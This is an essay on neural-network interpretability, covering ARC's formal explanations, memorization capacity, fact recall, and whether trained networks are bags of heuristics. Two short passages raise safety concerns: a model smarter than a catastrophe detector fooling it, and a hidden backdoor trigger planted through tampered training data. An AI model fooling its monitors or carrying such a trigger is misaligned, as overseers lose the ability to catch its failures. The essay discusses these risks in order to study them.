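ARC thinks that neural networks generally consist of mathematical structures too complicated for people to understand fully. It expects explanations to be written in a formal language and describes its goal as "full, algorithmic understanding". In its view, most other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that is accessible to people.

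ARC wants explanations for uses such as a training scheme in which a detector classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, and another trains the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both need an estimate of a probability that may be far too small to measure by sampling. A readable summary that covers 99% of a network's behavior could leave out the rare inputs that cause catastrophes. Even a perfect summary would be no use if a person had to read it at every step of training.

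Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation helps the listener understand why something happened, and that it is valuable because it helps people monitor, steer and debug AI systems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly argue that users' behavior should determine what counts as "interpretable". If understanding is something people have, a file that only an algorithm can use doesn't provide it, however accurate the algorithm's estimates are.

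Part of this is a disagreement about the word "understanding". Someone could accept that ARC's method would work and still call it calculation rather than understanding. A more important question is whether people need to be able to answer questions that nobody thought of in advance. ARC's estimator produces an answer to a given question, and in the training scheme the detector determines that question. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

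The apartment experiments give some support to both sides. In all four experiments, people who could see the formula were no better at correcting its mistake than people who couldn't, so readable explanations are not a reliable way to catch rare failures. But an estimator could calculate how often the formula overprices apartments with too many bathrooms only after someone thought to ask about bathrooms, and the researchers thought to ask because they could read the formula.

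## Explaining how a network computes without restating what it knows

The apartment formula has at most eight coefficients, and anyone who learned them all would know everything it could do. A language model also stores facts that follow from no rule. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of Hackergame, a hacking contest first held at a Chinese university in 2014. Nobody can work out that year from other facts. Someone who can narrow it to about 500 years still needs about 9 bits to specify it. A complete description of a model that can answer such questions has to contain the answers. So either large language models have no short explanation, or an explanation can leave the facts out.

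A programmer can explain how a database engine files, finds and returns a record without listing any records, and the explanation is as long for a hundred records as for a billion. The same kind of explanation for a network would cover the mechanism, which is how the network stores a fact, finds it and uses it in an answer, and leave out the contents, which are the facts themselves. The contents resemble the leftover noise in the weights because neither has a shorter description, but replacing the facts changes the network's answers, whereas replacing harmless noise with fresh noise does not.

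### How much a network can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits a sender would need to transmit the sequences if the receiver already had the trained network. The reduction is the amount the network has stored. It grew as they added sequences and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training may not find the best way to store the data, so the true capacity could be higher.

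Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held no data. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or 11% of its file size at 32 bits per weight. A model of that size may train on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times its capacity, so it can memorize only a small fraction. In experiments on ordinary text, networks memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less and learned more general patterns.

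Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. For a model with 8 billion weights, the estimates range from roughly 6 to 31 billion bits. These are capacities, and a real model also uses its weights for grammar and reasoning. But even 6 billion bits would fill more than 250,000 pages, so if facts take up much of a model's capacity, no one could read a complete description of the model.

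In the experiments with invented facts, rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. The precision that engineers can often discard may therefore matter in a network that is full of facts.

Li offers evidence that facts and skills compress differently. On common benchmarks, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion. On Li's test of obscure facts, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li chose questions that no rule can answer, so the answers are hard to compress by design. Even so, better training could have packed more facts into each weight, and apparently it hasn't.

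### Looking for the engine

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda tried to find out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

In outline, the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. The neurons in the next five layers then turn the combined name into activations from which the sport is easy to read, and attention in later layers carries the sport to the end of the prompt. Those five layers of neurons alone gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

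The team then tried to explain how those five layers do the lookup. Adding up evidence from the two names can't be enough. If a neuron's score were a sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname, its scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as its scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. It couldn't respond to the two basketball players without also responding to at least one of the invented names. So the network has to recognize the combination, and the team tested two ideas about how:

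| Idea | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons recognize a whole name and supply every fact about that person | The five layers work independently | Cutting the connections between them did significant damage |
| | The same neurons matter for every fact about Michael Jordan | For nine facts, mostly different neurons mattered |
| Early layers scramble names into unrelated codes, and later layers look the codes up | Nobody can read the sport from the early layers | A simple classifier could, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer |
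| | Known and unknown names get the same treatment | Known names produced larger outputs |

The strong versions of both ideas are false. A weaker version of the scrambling idea may be right, since the layers did break up much of the additive structure, but the team found it very hard to test. They also found a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the "External" in "External Links".

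The team concluded that there may be little more to find. When a network follows a rule, its intermediate results can stand for things the rule uses, such as edges in an image. An athlete's name gives almost no clue to the sport, so the intermediate results have nothing useful to stand for. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the only way to describe it is to list its output for every name. Google DeepMind sets out this view in a companion post, where each neuron is a lookup table and the network adds the tables together. After six or seven person-months, the team recommended treating the early layers as one large table and studying how later layers use its output.

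This argument rules out intermediate results that mean something about athletes, but not an explanation of the mechanism. A hash table, for example, scrambles each key into a meaningless number, yet programmers can explain it completely because the number determines where to look for the record. The team accepts that the lookup might have some structure of this kind, such as many weak guesses that combine to give the right answer despite individual errors. But whenever one such hypothesis failed, many similar ones remained, and the team had no efficient way to search them.

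The test case may also have been too small. If the three sports are equally common, 1,500 answers take about 2,400 bits, which about 660 weights could store at 3.6 bits each. The five layers have roughly 260 million weights, so they must do much more than recall these sports. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) argues that such layers perform two operations, combining features and recalling facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that recall itself uses several independent mechanisms, whose contributions add up to favor the right answer.

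Researchers can also build an engine themselves. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for layers of neurons that store a chosen list of facts without retraining. The recipe doesn't depend on which facts are on the list, so it is the kind of explanation the database analogy calls for. But a recipe in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as training does to store the same number of facts. Trained networks therefore store facts more efficiently, in a way the recipe doesn't explain.

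### Removing the contents

If mechanism and contents are separate, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, averaged over a large sample of text. A mechanism that many inputs share makes the loss curve along the same direction each time, so its average stays high. A memorized passage relies on directions that matter for few other inputs, so its contribution to the average is tiny. The researchers removed low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, and compared its scores with the original's:

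| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model originally completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, but only 3.4% afterwards. Its loss on ordinary text rose by about a quarter of a bit per token. The model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78%, while its accuracy on the largest city in a given country barely changed. Shortening a description of the weights until the average loss starts to rise will probably lose rare facts first too.

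This is good evidence that reciting text and logical reasoning rely on different directions in the weights. It is weaker evidence that how a model computes can be cleanly separated from what it knows, because the edited model kept most of its factual answers and lost more accuracy on arithmetic than on facts. In one example, it reproduced the original model's working exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized sums or needs narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They also warn that memorized text may come back after further training.

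Designers can instead build a network that stores some of its knowledge separately. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a module called Engram to a language model. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers, looks up those rows in a large table, and adds their contents to the activations. A gate reduces the contribution of rows that don't fit the context. The table held 5.7 billion of the model's 27 billion weights. With the table switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Part of the drop may be because the model had never trained without the table. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model also has Engram layers.

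Even here, knowledge and reasoning are not fully separated. The Engram model scored about 3 points higher on a broad test of knowledge and 5 points higher on a test of reasoning than a model of the same size without a table. Cheng and colleagues think that with the table, the early layers no longer have to recognize names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a model to fetch facts from an outside database. Training ignores the model's errors on the fetched values, so it puts little pressure on the model to memorize them. The researchers could make the model forget chosen facts while preserving its general performance. *Co-LMLM* (2026) uses a similar design and contrasts it with ordinary training, which stores knowledge in the same weights as language and reasoning skills.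 Comparing a network to a database is almost literally accurate for these models, but only because people designed them to look facts up.

### When a lookup table is enough

Researchers can apply ARC's rule to ordinary networks. Under this rule, a lookup table is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network gives the right sport for all 1,500 athletes. A table of the answers takes about 2,400 bits and removes about 2,400 bits of surprise, so the total is unchanged. The table can still count as a full explanation because training must have used about 2,400 bits of optimization to get 1,500 unrelated answers right.

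The table for the larger of two numbers fails the same test, because a one-line rule gives the same answers. So before researchers call something a lookup table, they need a reason to think no shorter explanation exists, beyond their own failure to understand it.

Describing a network's answers takes fewer bits if the reader already has the facts. Suppose a network gives the right founding year for 700 of 1,000 organizations. Listing all its answers takes about 9,000 bits. If the reader has a reference book with the correct years, we only need to specify which 700 answers are right, which takes about 880 bits, and list the 300 wrong ones, which takes about 2,700. The total is about 3,600 bits, most of which are used to list the wrong answers.

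### Where mechanism and contents blur

Google DeepMind distinguishes pure memorization from "memorisation with rules of thumb", where earlier examples help a little with new ones. Even recalling athletes' sports isn't quite pure memorization, since a surname alone predicts the sport better than chance.

Facts sometimes follow, wholly or partly, from other facts. Anyone who knows that Michael Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, and that the Bulls are a basketball team, doesn't need to store his sport separately. The fact about the Bulls works like a rule, but it is also an entry in a table of teams. Partial connections save bits too. If 1,000 people each have two yes-or-no facts, and the two agree for 95% of them, the facts take about 1,290 bits instead of 2,000. It's unclear whether the connection between the two facts belongs to the network's mechanism or the contents it stores.

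There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of the answers takes about 76,000 bits. The rule for addition is far shorter, but it would misdescribe a network that stored the table. Someone who assumed that OLMo-2 adds by a general rule would probably have expected its arithmetic to survive the edit as well as its logic did.

Most English nouns form the plural by adding "s", but "child" becomes "children". Other exceptions follow their own rules, as when "city" becomes "cities", and each of these rules takes fewer bits than a list of the words it covers. A rule that covers only "mouse" and "louse" probably wouldn't save any bits. Counting bits shows which plurals the shortest description would produce by rule and which it would list, but a trained network may divide them differently.

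### What a summary without the contents can predict

A summary of the mechanism can predict what nearly all networks with that mechanism have in common, regardless of which facts they store. For example, it can predict that switching off Engram's table will hurt factual answers more than reading comprehension, or roughly how many facts a model of a given size can hold.

An explanation of how a network computes that leaves out the facts it has learned can't predict whether the network will answer a particular question correctly. Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o could confirm that Hackergame existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. An account of how language models recall facts could be true of both models and still not predict this difference.

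This is rarely a problem for a database, because someone who understands the engine can run a command that lists every record. An ordinary network has no such command, so people can ask it only the questions they think of, and a wrong answer may look just like a right one.

Some stored records matter much more than others. Someone who tampers with training could make a model behave badly whenever its input contains a certain phrase. A trigger of 20 random letters takes about 94 bits, a tiny part of a model that can store billions, and a summary that leaves out the stored contents would leave out the trigger too. Researchers could check how much of the loss is due to the facts they have found, but a trigger that never appears in the test text doesn't affect that loss. Backdoors like this are part of ARC's reason for building explanations during training.

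## Whether trained networks are bags of heuristics with no short explanation

A summary that leaves out a network's stored facts is useful only if the way the network computes can be described briefly. Some researchers doubt that it can, because they think a trained network is mostly a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that are each right on some inputs and together produce the network's behavior.

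*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer but doesn't fully implement the correct rule. For example, assuming that a distance in kilometers is longer than one in meters is a heuristic, because it fails for 1 kilometer and 2,500 meters. Converting both distances to meters and comparing them always works, so it isn't a heuristic.

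A network can be a bag of heuristics and still have a short explanation, if the bag is small or if one recipe generates all the rules. Explanatory irreducibility is the further claim that a network has no faithful explanation much shorter than itself. People who make this claim may mean any of three things:

1. Nobody has found a short explanation that is accurate enough to be useful.
2. No such explanation exists.
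3. No such explanation exists that people could follow.

Nobody has found a short and accurate explanation of a large language model. But this is only weak evidence that none exists, partly because researchers recognize simple rules more easily than complicated structure. There could also be a short explanation that an algorithm can use but people can't follow.

### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

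Arithmetic is a good test because its rules are very short, but a network might not use them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for all four basic operations.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identifies the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic by running the model on one problem, swapping in a single component's activations from another problem, and measuring how much the answer changes. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and layers of neurons in the second half of the model compute the answer there. On a scale where 0 is the model with every component fixed at its average activation and 1 is the full model, these parts alone scored 0.96.

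About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough for each operation. One of these neurons fires for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder, such as whether the first number is even.

Each rule leaves many answers possible, but a few together can pick out one. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule for even answers leaves 16. Adding a rule for answers with a remainder of 3 after division by 5 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for answers between 140 and 160 leaves only 158. Real neurons add to the scores of candidates instead of eliminating them, so the network can still answer correctly if one rule is wrong.

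Nikankin and colleagues wrote a list of rule types and used a program to check which neurons fit them. It matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule type. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

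They also tested whether the model makes mistakes when too few rules apply, and it doesn't seem to. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that their activity has recognizable patterns, but weaker evidence that the rules are a complete account. A neuron counted as matching a rule if the problems it responded to overlapped with the rule's by more than 60%. The experiments also removed neurons instead of replacing them with the written rules, so nobody knows how accurate the rules would be on their own.

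Even so, the bag is short compared with the weights. If each rule takes a generous 100 bits, 3,200 rules take 320,000 bits, or about 14 pages. These neurons have 12,288 weights each, about 39 million in total, which take 630 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A table of every sum up to 1,000 takes about 5 million bits. The bag is therefore roughly 2,000 times shorter than the neurons' weights and 16 times shorter than the table, but still thousands of times longer than "a + b".

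### One recipe for a thousand Othello rules

In 2024 four researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, found something similar in a 25-million-weight network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned from sequences of random legal moves. In Othello, a player can place a piece on an empty square if a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces connects it to one of the player's own.

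*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* counts 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. Some neurons fire almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board. Such neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% with a looser standard for a match.

The network also has to work out who owns each piece, and its rules for this are cruder. One is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent". This rule gives the wrong answer if the player already owned B4 or C4, but later layers usually correct the error. The researchers' best guess is that the network is a bag of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out that it also learned a short algorithm.

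In a comment on the post, one reader argued that a bag of rules can itself be an algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves loops over the squares and directions. Once compiled, it runs as a long series of local checks. If a network does all the checks at once, the loop disappears and the checks look unrelated. Complexity theorists face a similar problem with circuits, each of which handles only one input size, and they ask whether one short program can generate the right circuit for every size. The reader suggested applying the same test to heuristics.

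The 1,036 patterns have a short description. Each consists of a square, a direction and the number of opposing pieces in the line, and exactly 1,036 such combinations fit on the board. Listing them separately takes about 12 bits each, or 12,400 bits in total, while a program that generates them all takes a few hundred. But this program describes the game better than it describes the network, because some patterns had no matching neuron. There may be no similarly short program for the rules that determine who owns each piece.

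Other commenters pointed out that the network's depth may leave few alternatives to heuristics. The obvious way to track the board is to update it after every move, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. One commenter thought a bag of heuristics might be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems.

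They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, a simple function of masses and distance. If it already relied on Newton's laws, it should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits those predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses and positions.

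Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics. Their results show that it doesn't readily apply Newton's law to a new task. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it uses five separate rules, because this kind of search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly error.

A short method can also predict orbits without using forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and an ellipse takes only a few numbers to specify. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits, giving them exact coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of bins. A linear readout of the network's activations recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when the input included 100 past positions, but with only two it recovered the force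 almost perfectly instead.

The networks that saw more positions made better predictions, so for this task the ellipse was the more useful description. A readout shows only that the information is present, and Vafa's network may use neither method. But a network may have a short explanation even if researchers don't find Newton's law in it, because they may be looking for the wrong one.

### Adding by turning circles

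In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Nikankin and colleagues. They tested three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

They found that the activations for a number follow a line plus four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, as in the small networks trained on modular addition. For 27 + 35, the circles give:

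| Period | 27 | 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 (from 12) |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (even) |

The largest circle would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 180 degrees on the smallest.

In GPT-J, attention heads carry the circles for both numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into circles for the sum, and later layers convert those into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations with values from the nine-term formula for the line and circles, the effect on the answer was 86% as large as with the real activations. They couldn't isolate how the layers add the angles. They also suggest that the models may use several methods, of which this is only one, and the evidence for it was weaker in Llama.

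The two accounts may describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10), which is 1 when the sum a + b ends in 2, 0.81 when it ends in 1 or 3, and lower otherwise. If the neuron fires only when its input exceeds 0.9, a researcher who looks at when it fires will write "the sum ends in 2", while one who looks at its input will write a cosine. Both are right, but the cosine also shows that the neuron belongs to a family, and that one formula gives the rule for every last digit.

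A range rule is harder to translate. An input with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 stays high from 150 to 180, but it is equally high from 50 to 80. A neuron that responds only to 150–180 must use something else, perhaps the line. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of the mechanism, and their account also covers multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula did worse than a generic approximation on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

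Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two levels more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they took the part of the activations that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and copied it into another question about months, the model tended to answer February. When the model got a month question wrong, it had often still calculated the right sum.

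In one layer, 28 neurons do much of this adding, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own period, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the right place on that group's circle. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one that fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum and one that fires when two even numbers give an even sum. On its own, each is a parity heuristic. Without these two neurons, the model's predictions spread to neighboring numbers.

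So at least in this layer of Llama, the heuristics are parts of a method that can be described much more briefly than by listing neurons, and the model reuses it for several tasks. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, and they warn that other models may work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. Models trained only on addition developed circles when they had to produce the answer in several tokens. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the one a model learned depended on the training method.

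Even when a network's method is short to state, a detailed description of how its neurons carry it out can be long. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 27 fitted numbers to describe the input of each of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J. At 8 bits each, that is about a million bits, roughly 300 times fewer than the incoming weights they replace. With these fitted inputs, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real ones. Describing only the model's answers takes far fewer bits. The rule "a + b" plus a list of GPT-J's roughly 1,950 mistakes takes about 22,000 bits if the wrong answers are also between 0 and 198, compared with 76,000 for a table of all its answers.

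### Arguments that no short explanation exists

Nearly all functions have no short description, for the same reason that few random strings can be compressed by much. This is the most general argument that trained networks have no short explanation, but a trained network is far from a typical function. GPT-2's weights, for example, are a much shorter description than a table of its outputs for every possible input.

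The weights may be compressible too, because training selects them for doing well instead of drawing them at random. Trained networks also give right answers on new inputs, which takes some regularity. For example, the networks that pick the largest of four numbers were trained on only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they can't have stored the answers one by one. Vafa and colleagues cite a theorem that no learning method beats any other on average if every function is equally possible. A method that works must therefore suit the regularities in its data. However, a regularity in the task guarantees only that the right answers have a short description, and the network's way of computing them might not have one.

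*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than a model must be wrong on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, since a perfect explanation of the model's behavior is itself a program that reproduces it. But the theorem compares the explanation with the shortest description of the model, which may be far shorter than its weights. It also does not rule out a very short explanation that is wrong on one input in a billion.

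A second argument is that networks are complicated because the world is. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. That failure is good evidence against a few simple rules, but not against 10,000 of them, which people would have struggled to write by hand.

How many rules an explanation needs depends on how accurate it has to be. In Go, the example that Lillicrap and Kording use, a few rules matter most and very many others each matter a little. If a network has a million rules and the importance of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the top 1,000 account for 52% of the total importance, but reaching 90% takes about 237,000 rules and 99% takes about 866,000. If networks are like this, a short explanation could cover most of what they do, but a nearly complete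 one would be almost as long as the full list.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) gives more reason for optimism. It notes that only certain sets of weights do well on real images, and these sets may share properties that would allow a shorter description of all of them.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in AI Frontiers, is mostly about what people can understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distill its behavior into a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They add that compression loses edge cases, where risks often arise. They prefer to study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking each molecule.

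A paragraph probably can't explain a trained network, but few people would expect one to explain an operating system either. An explanation could be any length between a kilobyte and a terabyte. A bag of 10,000 rules at 100 bits each takes 125 kilobytes, or about 45 pages, and a person could study a few pages at a time if the rules didn't interact much. A short explanation also doesn't imply a small, fast model, because a short program can be slow. The point about edge cases is stronger, but it applies to top-down summaries too.

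In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram connects machine learning to computational irreducibility, his idea that the only way to find the outcome of some processes is to run every step. According to the publisher's summary of his book on the subject, he sees learning as sampling from the natural complexity of simple programs, which is why some of its successes are hard to explain.

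This argument is about computing time, not description length. Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells using a rule that can be written in 8 bits, yet the resulting pattern looks random. A process can therefore be irreducible in his sense and still have a very short description.

Wolfram's idea is a bigger problem for the tests that require predicting a network with less computation than running it takes. But an average can be easy to predict even when individual cases aren't. ARC's estimates for wide random networks are one example, since the weights of those networks have no short description. Some people extend Wolfram's argument to AI agents, whose behavior also depends on a complicated environment. Such an environment makes exact predictions of long interactions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out cruder ones.

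### Does "it's all heuristics" predict anything?

Researchers have also argued online about whether the bag of heuristics is a real hypothesis. One proponent defined a heuristic as a simple, local function that people can interpret, such as a lookup or a yes-or-no test, and proposed that networks consist entirely of heuristics. The proponent guessed that explaining a single run of a model might take a thousand to a million of them.

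A critic replied that the idea can't be wrong, because anyone can break any computation into simple steps. The proponent had already conceded that this works for anything if the bag can be infinitely large, but thought it was easier to test the claim that people could understand the result. The critic answered that the definition doesn't imply people could understand it, because every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand but a few billion of them together are not.

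The critic suggested adding limits that could turn out to be false, such as that each heuristic depends on fewer than five in earlier layers, passes on no more than 30 bits, or has fewer than five uses. The proponent preferred to do more experiments before committing to numbers. That is a reasonable way to start, but until someone sets limits like these, finding more heuristics can't count against the hypothesis or do much to support it.

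Description length can also test whether the rules found in a network explain it. Someone could write down the rules, run them in place of the neurons, and count the bits needed to state the rules and correct their errors. If the total came close to the length of the weights, the rules would explain very little, however readable each one was. The Othello researchers planned to do part of this test by rebuilding their network by hand from the rules they had found.

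The limits also depend on what counts as a single heuristic. The 28 addition neurons in Llama have four known uses: ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. A fifth use would exceed the critic's limit, unless all of them count as one use, adding two numbers.
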